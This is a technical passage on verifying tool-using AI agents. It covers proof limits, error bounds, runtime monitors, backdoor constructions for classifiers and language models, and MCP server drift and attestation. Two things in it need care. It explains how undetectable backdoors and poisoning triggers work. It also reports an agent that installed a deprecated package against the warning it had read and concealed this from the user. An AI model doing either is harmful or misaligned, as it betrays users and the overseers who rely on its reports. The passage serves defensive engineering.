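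Verification may cover only some of a network's inputs, even if the network was trained to be easy to verify. One such image classifier was right on 83.5% of its test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the answer would stay right if each colour value changed by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and an unfinished newcomer did so 955 times. Many tools use exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its results, so an input very close to the border between two labels may get a different answer in practice. The organisers hope eventually to require every report that a property holds to come with a proof that other software can check.

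Text raises another difficulty, because adding 0.1 to a word means nothing. One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, handles this in a way that would suit Labeller. It uses sentences from two collections, one of them about medical advice, along with variants of each sentence that have the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier had to prove that a small network gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence.

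Such a proof covers only the small network of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new wording of a private sentence may also fall outside the box. The guarantee holds for boxes of numbers, but nobody has proved which files end up in them.

### Connecting proved regions to a whole system

A proof about one region becomes useful when it is connected to the rest of the system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed making this connection with the assume-guarantee rule. The method first groups known inputs that have the same label and lie close together. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the group's label throughout the region.

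They applied the method to collision-avoidance networks like those in the competition, starting from 2,662,704 inputs with known answers, and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them, the network always gave the correct advice. In the other 52, it never gave one particular kind of wrong advice, which the paper calls *targeted safety*. This weaker guarantee can be enough when some errors are worse than others. For example, a traffic-light classifier may be tolerable if it mistakes green for yellow, but not if it mistakes red for green. Similarly, Labeller only causes inconvenience when it marks a public file as private, so the team could concentrate on proving that it never marks anything as public in the regions around private files.

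To show how the proofs fit together, Păsăreanu and colleagues worked through the example of a car's emergency brake that relies on a classifier to recognise traffic lights from camera pictures. The brake's contract is that if the classifier reports red, the car stops within three seconds. The classifier's contract is that every picture in a proved region gets the same label as the region's centre. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops within three seconds for any red light whose picture lies in a proved region labelled red. They worked this out on paper and did not test it on a car.

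The classifier has no contract for a picture outside all the regions, so a run-time guard has to detect such a picture and make the car do something safe. Labeller would need the same kind of guard, which would treat any file outside the proved regions as private. If the regions cover only a few of the organisation's files, the agent will rarely be able to send anything outside the organisation.

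### A contract with an error rate

Most teams will test their classifier instead of proving regions. Tests can support a contract of this form:

```
classify
  ensures   on files drawn in the same way as the test files, at most
            0.1% of answers are wrong (with 95% confidence)
```

The reasoning is the same as for 300 successful calls to a module. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction p of files passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

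(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 files, the bound is about 0.1%. One mistake would raise it to about 0.16%. These are good results for machine learning, but if the agent makes 10,000 calls a day, a rate of 0.1% still allows about ten errors a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the team can't establish that from these tests. To lower the bound to one error a year, the team would need about 11 million correct answers in a row. If a person needs a minute to label each file, preparing that test would take about 90 years of full-time work.

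A better choice of test files helps more than a larger number. Suppose 5% of the organisation's files are private. A random sample of 3,000 then contains only about 150 private ones, and 150 correct answers give a bound of about 2% on the share of private files that the classifier misses. With 500 private files among each day's 10,000, that again allows ten misses a day, and every one of them could become a leak. If the team instead tests 3,000 private files and finds no misses, the bound for private files falls to 0.1%, or one miss every two days. The sample still has to resemble the private files that the agent will meet. (DCIChecker's reported recall was too high because its sample didn't resemble the full set of tools.)

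An agent may use several learned components for one job. Suppose a text recogniser turns scanned pages into text before Labeller reads them. If component i fails on at most a fraction pᵢ of jobs, then

P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The bounds on the components' failure rates add up, even if the failures are related. Two components with bounds of 0.1% have a combined bound of 0.2%, and ten have a combined bound of 1%, or up to 100 failures in 10,000 jobs. The chances that the bounds are wrong also add up. If ten bounds each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold could be as low as 50%. To get 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 99.5%, which takes about 5,300 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

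The miss rates of two classifiers can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. If both check each file and each misses 0.1% of private ones, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of one in a million. But two classifiers trained on similar files will probably misclassify many of the same ones, and in the worst case the second catches nothing that the first missed.

Zheng and colleagues point out that combining probabilistic guarantees requires keeping the assumptions behind each one. In the example, the team must test Labeller on the recogniser's actual output, including its spelling mistakes, because testing on clean text would give a bound for a different kind of input.

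All these bounds no longer hold if the inputs change. Suppose the organisation buys another company, and 2% of the organisation's files are now in a language the tests didn't cover. The classifier could be wrong on all of them, so the bound on the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, or 210 errors a day.

An attacker who finds one wording that the classifier gets wrong can use it every time, without waiting for the inputs to change by chance. By the same formula, if each independent attempt to find such a wording succeeds with probability 0.1%, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A statistical contract is therefore suitable for ordinary errors, but the organisation shouldn't rely on it where someone has a reason to defeat the classifier.

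### Safety that does not depend on the answer

The organisation can avoid the problem by designing the other modules so that no answer from Labeller can break the policy. For example, it could treat every file as private unless a person has marked it for publication, and let the classifier only add restrictions:

label = public if a person marked the file as public and `classify` returned public; otherwise private

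A file that nobody marked as public stays private whatever `classify` returns. The proof has two cases, one for each possible result, and doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, training or error rate. It also holds if an attacker chooses the files.

The drawback is that people must now mark files for publication themselves, and Labeller only catches some of their mistakes. The proved claim is also narrower than the original policy, because a private file can still be published if a person wrongly marks it as public and the classifier misses the mistake.

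In some systems, no such rule is possible. A car that has to stop at red lights and go at green ones needs its camera to be right at least some of the time. The 2018 proposal left open how to work out exactly what a network has to get right. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues did this by leaving the network out of the analysis, allowing its outputs to be anything, and computing the weakest assumption about them that keeps the rest of the system safe.

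The case study was TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera picture to estimate how far the plane is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into three strips and the headings into three ranges, which gives the network nine possible outputs. Their model of the controller and the aircraft had 99 states, and the assumption they computed had 7. With 101 strips, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

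The assumption allows many errors. For example, when the plane is in the right-hand strip and pointing further right, the only safe command is to turn left. The network can report the centre strip with the correct heading, or the correct strip with a roughly straight heading, and the controller will still turn left. Any output that leads to a different command violates the assumption.

Nobody could prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because that would require a model of the camera, the light and everything that might appear in a picture. Instead, a runtime monitor compares the network's outputs with the assumption and aborts the journey at the first violation. The monitor can't observe the plane's true position, but in this model it can calculate the position from the starting point and the commands so far. The seven states of the assumption match the seven positions that the plane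 can safely reach. The guarantee therefore depends on a model in which each command has exactly one result, and it doesn't cover a plane that skids or meets a gust of wind.

The monitor would also interrupt many journeys. To estimate how often, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 pictures. In their published model, the network misclassifies a plane in the right-hand strip as being in the centre strip 39.8% of the time. The monitored system never broke either safety rule, but the probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey grew longer. That probability rose much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

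The same reasoning gives a weaker requirement for Labeller if the organisation doesn't want people to mark every file:

if item is private and an outsider can open the destination, the answer must be private

No other error violates the policy, at least if the organisation applies the classifier again to every copy. If only 200 of the 10,000 daily calls involve a destination open to outsiders, an error rate of 0.1% on those calls would cause an average of one dangerous error every five days instead of ten a day. The team would have to take its test files from such calls. A monitor like TaxiNet's wouldn't help, because the labels of earlier files don't indicate whether the next one is private. It could guarantee the policy only by blocking every copy to such a destination.

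Since then, researchers have continued to focus more on building guarantees around the network than on completely verifying the network itself. In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues conclude that directly verifying large models still faces severe problems with scale and with deciding what to prove. They recommend a design called *Simplex*, in which a learned controller does the work while a monitor checks the conditions for safe operation. When those conditions fail, a much simpler, verified controller takes over. In a drone, the simple controller might hover or abort the flight, and in a tool, it could refuse the call or ask a person. The agenda draws on earlier systems but reports no test of the complete design.

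### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The discussion so far assumes that the classifier's developers trained it honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can hide a *backdoor* in a classifier, a secret way to change its answer to any input by altering that input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that decides on loans, and the supplier then sells applicants advice on how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. Testing the model on ordinary applications doesn't reveal the backdoor.

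Their results cover two kinds of tester. The first can run the model but can't look inside it. Against this tester, the supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check. The altered model checks the small details of each input for a valid signature and changes its answer only when it finds one. Without the key, a tester who can run both the altered model and the original still can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, and the security of software updates relies on the same assumption.

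The other tester sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They still look like ordinary noise, but they hide a secret direction, and shifting an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's answer. An efficient tester could distinguish these numbers from untampered ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Depending on the type of model, this is either a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or the *planted clique* problem of finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

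The result for the tester who sees everything covers only two simple types of model, one built from random wave-shaped functions and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. "Efficient" here means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The guarantee of secrecy would disappear if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems.

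Still, the result limits neural-network verification. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could usually prove that honestly trained models of these types are robust. It could never prove this for a backdoored model, because every input to that model has a nearby input that gets a different answer. The verifier could therefore be used to tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, which is impossible if the cryptographic assumptions hold. However, a sound proof that a model is robust in one region still rules out the backdoor working inside that region.

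A backdoor in Labeller's classifier would defeat a statistical contract, because random tests would almost never include an altered file. The rule that the classifier can only add restrictions would still hold, because its proof covered every answer the classifier could give.

Goldwasser and colleagues also studied three countermeasures that don't require finding the backdoor:

| Countermeasure | Main limit |
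|---|---|
| The supplier proves that it ran the agreed training, with random numbers that it didn't choose | much more computation, and little help if the customer also depends on the supplier's expertise |
| The customer trains the model a little further | backdoors based on signatures can survive |
| The customer adds random noise to each input | a supplier who knows the type and amount of noise can design around it |

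A later reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), considers an attacker who can only tamper with training data. The attacker adds examples with false labels so that the model learns a secret rule for recognising trigger inputs. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

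Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This is reassuring only in limited circumstances. The defender needs examples of real triggers, which may become available only after an attack, and reconstructing a rule is different from noticing that a backdoor exists. The theorem also excludes backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers, so the 2022 result still holds. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights. The theorem therefore offers some reassurance to an organisation that trains Labeller itself,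 with its own random numbers, even if it doesn't trust all of its training files, but not to one that buys a finished model and can't know how the supplier produced the weights.

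## Keeping the result valid as modules change

Every result so far, from the proof about LocalFiles to the error rate for Labeller, applies to specific code and interfaces. When the LocalFiles team releases a new version, the agent runs code that the old proof doesn't cover. The organisation needs to know which checks to repeat, and it also needs to detect the change, which can be harder.

### What to recheck

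A modular check on a module uses the module's own code, its own interface and the interfaces it statically depends upon. Its result can change only if one of these does, which gives a simple recheck rule:

- If a module's code changes but its interface doesn't, recheck that module.
- If a module's interface changes, recheck that module and every module that depends upon the interface.

Suppose the agent has grown to twelve modules. Photos and Wiki are two more kinds of storage, Backup copies items to the drive, and Calendar sends invitations through Mail. Sharing contains the case that revokes access to drive documents, so it refers to CloudDrive.

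| Module | Interfaces it depends upon |
|---|---|
| core, Mail, Weather, WebSearch | none |
| LocalFiles, CloudDrive, Photos, Wiki, Labeller | core |
| Sharing, Backup | core, CloudDrive |
| Calendar | Mail |

The number of rechecks then depends on what changes:

| Change | Modules to recheck | Number |
|---|---|---|
| any one module's code | that module | 1 |
| Mail's interface | Mail, Calendar | 2 |
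| CloudDrive's interface | CloudDrive, Sharing, Backup | 3 |
| core's interface | core and the seven modules that depend upon it | 8 |
| any other interface | the module that declares it | 1 |

The organisation would run 12 module checks if every module changed its code once, and 22 if every module changed its interface once. Rechecking all 12 modules after each of 12 changes would take 144 checks.

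The argument that combines the modules uses only their contracts, so it still holds when a module's code changes, as long as the new code passes its own check. If a contract changes, someone has to recheck each step that used the changed clause. The check of the assembled list of cases also has to run again whenever a module adds or removes a kind or a case.

The language model is an exception because it reads every tool's description. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model modify 123 servers in ways that real servers had changed, then gave agents the same tasks with the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or altering tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. A runtime monitor's guarantee still holds after such a change, because it doesn't depend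 on what the model does. But the agent's measured task completion rate may be out of date after a change to any of the twelve interfaces.

### When callers can skip the recheck

Eight rechecks for one edit to core is a lot, especially if several companies own the modules. In 1994 Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out a condition under which callers don't need one. They were studying object-oriented programs, where code written for one type of object may receive an object of a more specialised type. They required that anything provable about objects of the general type also be true of the specialised ones. This relation is called *behavioural subtyping*, and it works equally well for an old version O and a new version N of a tool:

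Pre_O ⇒ Pre_N (the new version demands no more)

Post_N ⇒ Post_O (it promises no less)

Effects_N ⊆ Effects_O (it adds no effects)

Teaching slides from the University of Virginia give the first two conditions in this form and add that the replacement may not introduce new kinds of error. The same rule of program logic that governs how an organisation may adapt a publisher's contract applies here. Code that meets the new contract also meets the old one, and the caller's check relied only on the old one. As *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (2011) points out, nobody then has to verify unchanged callers again.

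Suppose the CloudDrive team proposes three changes to its version of `transfer`. One is a size limit of 2 GB. If the limit becomes a precondition, the new version can't stand in for the old one, because it requires more of callers than the old contract, which allowed larger files. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) similarly concludes that a queue with a maximum length can't stand in for an unlimited one. The team could instead declare a new failure, `TooLarge`, but a plan that a verifier has already approved has no branch for it and could get stuck.

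Another proposal would change `transfer` so that, when the destination already has a `report.txt`, it saves the copy as `report (2).txt` and returns "ok" instead of reporting `NameTaken`. This weakens the old postcondition, which guaranteed that the copy would have the source's name. The contract also lets a caller repeat `transfer` freely after a broken connection, and with automatic renaming, every repeat would add another copy.

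The team also wants to send each file to an outside virus scanner before copying it. The new version would accept the same calls and produce the same copies, but contacting the scanner would be an additional effect. Sending a private file to the scanner would also break the organisation's policy.

By contrast, a version that preserved the file's modification date as well as its name and content would pass, because callers would still get everything they had before. But if core added this requirement to the shared contract for `transfer`, all four storage modules would have to meet it. The organisation would then recheck five of the eight modules, core and those four. It could skip Labeller, Sharing and Backup, because behavioural subtyping protects modules that only call the operation.

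A new version may also add operations. Suppose CloudDrive keeps `transfer` unchanged but adds `publish_link`, which lets anyone with the link open a document. Each old operation still passes the test, but an earlier proof may have assumed that nothing in CloudDrive could change access. Liskov and Wing addressed this with a condition on an object's history, which forbids new operations from making changes that were impossible with the old ones.

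A change can fail the test without breaking anything. *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Leavens and Naumann that behavioural subtyping is necessary and sufficient for reasoning from the old specification alone. "Necessary" here means necessary to cover every caller that could exist. If Backup never copies a file above 100 MB, the size limit won't affect it, but someone has to recheck Backup to establish that. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* calls the standard rules over-restrictive for similar reasons.

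With precise contracts, a verifier can try to prove the three conditions without reading any code. For tools that have only a description, a practical substitute is to require the replacement to pass all of the original's black-box tests, as Wayne suggests in a blog post. The organisation's contract tests can be used as these tests, although they cover only the calls they contain.

### Changes that nobody announces

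The recheck rule only helps an organisation that knows when a module has changed. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan expects most of the moves were routine, but a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and in either case different code may now be answering its calls.

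At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release. Liu and colleagues examined the version histories of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been altered or withdrawn by the latest version.

*Pinning* a server, which means naming one exact release in the configuration, may not prevent this, because the server's dependencies can still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a case, published in November 2026, from the lab of Corelight, a network security company. One pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit itself.

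The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. It installed the pinned release but did not use the project's *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the release depends on. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it selected those packages again from the public Python index. The recheck rule treats libraries as part of a module's code, so 15 sets of dependencies mean that at least 14 rechecks were due without anyone knowing.

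Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere. In a Lean community discussion (2025), the developer of an MCP server for the Lean proof assistant also traced a fault to uvx automatically updating the server's dependencies, and fixed it by specifying an exact version of the MCP library.

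### Freezing code and missing fixes

Corelight stopped the drift in five servers by pinning each one to a commit (a recorded state of the source code), installing it once from a lock file with hashes, launching it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and every time the installed packages matched the list from the day of installation.

Frozen servers don't receive security fixes, however. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. A flaw in MCP's official Python kit could let a malicious server steal login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw, but an agent frozen on an earlier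 version would remain exposed. Similarly, users of the Git server need version 2025.12.18, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*.

Automatic updates carry the opposite risk, because an attacker who takes over a package can publish a malicious release. Help Net Security notes that such a release may be available for only minutes or hours. Corelight's cache held 19 builds of one server, about one every two days, and each build was another chance to pick up a bad release. In June 2026 a worm spread through MCP-themed Python packages in this way and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants.

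Freezing is the better default, provided that someone watches for security notices. Waiting a few days before taking an ordinary update avoids most short-lived malicious releases and has little downside, but a fix for a known flaw shouldn't wait. James Lagermann, who ran the Corelight tests, reviews the servers he maintains every night and updates a vulnerable one the next morning. An organisation can keep to that schedule only if rechecking a module takes hours rather than days, which is a good reason to automate the module's proofs and contract tests. If the recheck takes longer, the organisation can withdraw the affected operations until the recheck is done.

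Docker, which publishes a catalogue of MCP servers, follows a version of this procedure. It pins servers to a commit. Whenever someone proposes a newer commit, two AI coding agents review the incoming code, and people make the final decision. Docker points out that text hidden in the code, such as a comment, could manipulate the reviewing agents too.

### Abandoned servers and old protocol versions

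The recheck rule never applies to modules that have stopped changing because nobody maintains them, but researchers may still find flaws in them that the original check missed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* covers transcripts in which Glow Labs, a security company's research team, saw agents install unmaintained servers. One agent, asked to set up a server for GitHub, chose an old Anthropic example instead of the server that GitHub maintains. The example's repository is marked as receiving no more security updates.

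Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent apparently took the server's name from its training data. This figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers, but the deprecated packages have been downloaded over 17.3 million times since July 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them, including one that lets an attacker run commands through a server meant for web browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived that server in May 2025, so a fix won't come from that repository.

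Marking a package as deprecated may not stop an agent from installing it. In one session the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. An organisation can prevent this by letting the agent use only an approved list of servers and removing abandoned ones from the list. A maintained replacement from another publisher has new code and usually a new interface, so the organisation should recheck everything that depended on the old one.

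New versions of the protocol can leave a working server behind as well. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists the changes:

| MCP version | Rules on proving who is calling |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | none; each developer decides |
| March 2025 | a common framework based on the OAuth 2.1 standard |
| June 2025 | access tokens must name the service they are for |
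| November 2025 | a new recommended way for clients to register |
| July 2026 | the older way of registering deprecated; clients must verify which login service replied |

All twelve modules depend on the protocol, so a revision to it is an interface change for each of them. The organisation can usually limit the recheck to the code that handles connections and logins, since the promise that `transfer` copies a file accurately doesn't involve tokens. Dhamsania infers from the changelogs, without measuring it, that older servers may not have kept up with revisions. Kraishan's scan supports this somewhat, flagging a serious weakness in 44.2% of the servers that still used a deprecated connection method and 12.3% of those using its successor. But only 308 servers used the old method, and some of the flagged weaknesses were false alarms.

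### ToolContractGate

An organisation can also look for changes at the moment of each call. Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, describes a program that does this for tools built on web services. An operator approves a service's OpenAPI document, a standard machine-readable description of its operations, and stores a contract together with the document's hash. ToolContractGate then runs ten checks on each request:

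| Check | Problem it reports | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | no approved contract has this name | block |
| Version | the request uses a version outside the approved set | block |
| Tool binding | the contract belongs to a different tool | block |
| Scope | the caller lacks a required permission | block |
| Input schema | the arguments don't fit the schema | block |
| Provenance | the OpenAPI document didn't match its hash at startup | block |
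| Side effect | the request declares stronger effects than the contract allows | block |
| Confirmation | the contract requires confirmation and the request reports none | block |
| Payload limit | the request is too large | warn |
| Audit class | the request declares weaker record-keeping than the contract requires | hold for review |

Gupta tested ToolContractGate on 45 invented requests, 35 of which contained a fault. It flagged all 35, blocking 29, holding 3 for review and letting 3 through with a warning. It allowed all 10 harmless requests. Checking the schema alone caught 8 faulty requests, because the other 27 had valid arguments but another fault, such as an outdated version or a missing permission.

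The comparison shows how much a schema leaves out. Gupta wrote the 35 cases to exercise the checks, and each involves a discrepancy that at least one check looks for, so the 35 out of 35 result doesn't estimate how many real changes the program would catch. He acknowledges that ten safe examples can't establish how often the program would block legitimate work. None of the 45 cases tests the provenance check. In a separate trial, editing the OpenAPI document while the program was running had no effect until a restart, because the program compares hashes only when it starts.

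The checks on effects and confirmation also rely on what the request declares. If the request omits its effects, ToolContractGate skips that comparison, so trusted software has to supply the information. The program returns only a decision, which the host must enforce.

The most important limitation is that the checks can miss changes in the service behind a tool. If a tool keeps its name, schema and read-only declaration but its service starts writing records, every check still passes. The checks would also miss the virus scanner in CloudDrive if the team added it without updating the contract.

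### What hashes, signatures and attestation add

All three techniques connect the code that runs to the code that someone checked. They differ in how much of the connection they cover:

| Technique | What it establishes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a tool definition | the declaration is the one approved | all the code behind it |
| Hash of a package | the files are the ones checked | dependencies without their own hashes |
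| Signature | the holder of a certain key released the files | whether that person was honest or careful |
| Build attestation | which source and build process produced the files | whether the source is correct |
| Remote attestation | which program a distant machine loaded | the services that program calls |

Small tools already exist for the first two. mcpseal checks the hashes of tool definitions. mcpguards' *mcp lock* records the version and hash of installed JavaScript packages and shows which have an attestation, but its sample output marks a Python server as "not lockable".

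A *build attestation* is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. It links the program users download to the source code a team checked, which a hash alone cannot do. Lawrence (2026), in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, an audit by the server's own makers, reports that Apollo attests its container images and signs its Mac program. Users on Linux and Windows should build the program themselves from a pinned commit.

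These methods work for code that the organisation can obtain. OX Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on machines the publisher controls, where outsiders can't verify the code, although it's unclear from Infosecurity Magazine's report whether this covers all servers or only suspicious ones. *Remote attestation* can help if the publisher cooperates. Some processors can hash the program they load and sign the hash with a key built into the hardware. The client sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, which prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The client then compares the hash with that of the program someone checked. The signed statement should also include the connection's encryption key, or the operator could show the client one program and pass its calls to another.

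Even this would establish little for many tools, because a server that only forwards requests can run exactly the approved code while the web service behind it changes daily. These techniques also don't help if the first version was already bad. OX reports that 82% of servers, presumably of those it judged malicious, were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare with.

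### After a postcondition fails

Checking results at run time can reveal a change that no hash covers. Suppose the agent copies a private file to the drive, and CloudDrive's `create` returns "ok". Under its contract, "ok" means that everyone who could open the folder at that moment was on the staff list. The client then reads the access settings and finds that a supplier could open the folder all along.

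Deleting the bad copy would not repair the proof about LocalFiles, because the proof relied on the clause being true of every call, and one counterexample makes it false. The conclusion that private local files never reach outsiders may still be true for other folders, but it is no longer proved.

Keeping the clause would also corrupt later checks. A verifier approves a call in an agent's plan if the statements it has accepted as true imply the tool's precondition. If those statements include both the clause and the observation that contradicts it, they imply every precondition, because a contradiction implies everything. The verifier would then approve any call. SOTERIA avoids this by stopping the agent.

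If the organisation has recorded which clauses each conclusion used, it can often suspend only the conclusions that relied on CloudDrive's `create` instead of stopping everything. These include Backup's results and the policy on private content for any copy to the drive. Mail and copies between local folders can continue because their proofs don't use that clause. The organisation also needs to recheck earlier copies to the drive, since the failure the client noticed may not have been the first.

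The organisation should suspend these conclusions without waiting to learn the cause. The drive may have been slow to update its settings, which reading them again would show. If the fault is in CloudDrive's code, the team can repair it and recheck one module. If the drive service can't meet the contract for `create` at all, core has to weaken the contract. Eight modules would then need rechecking, and the proof about LocalFiles may no longer hold.
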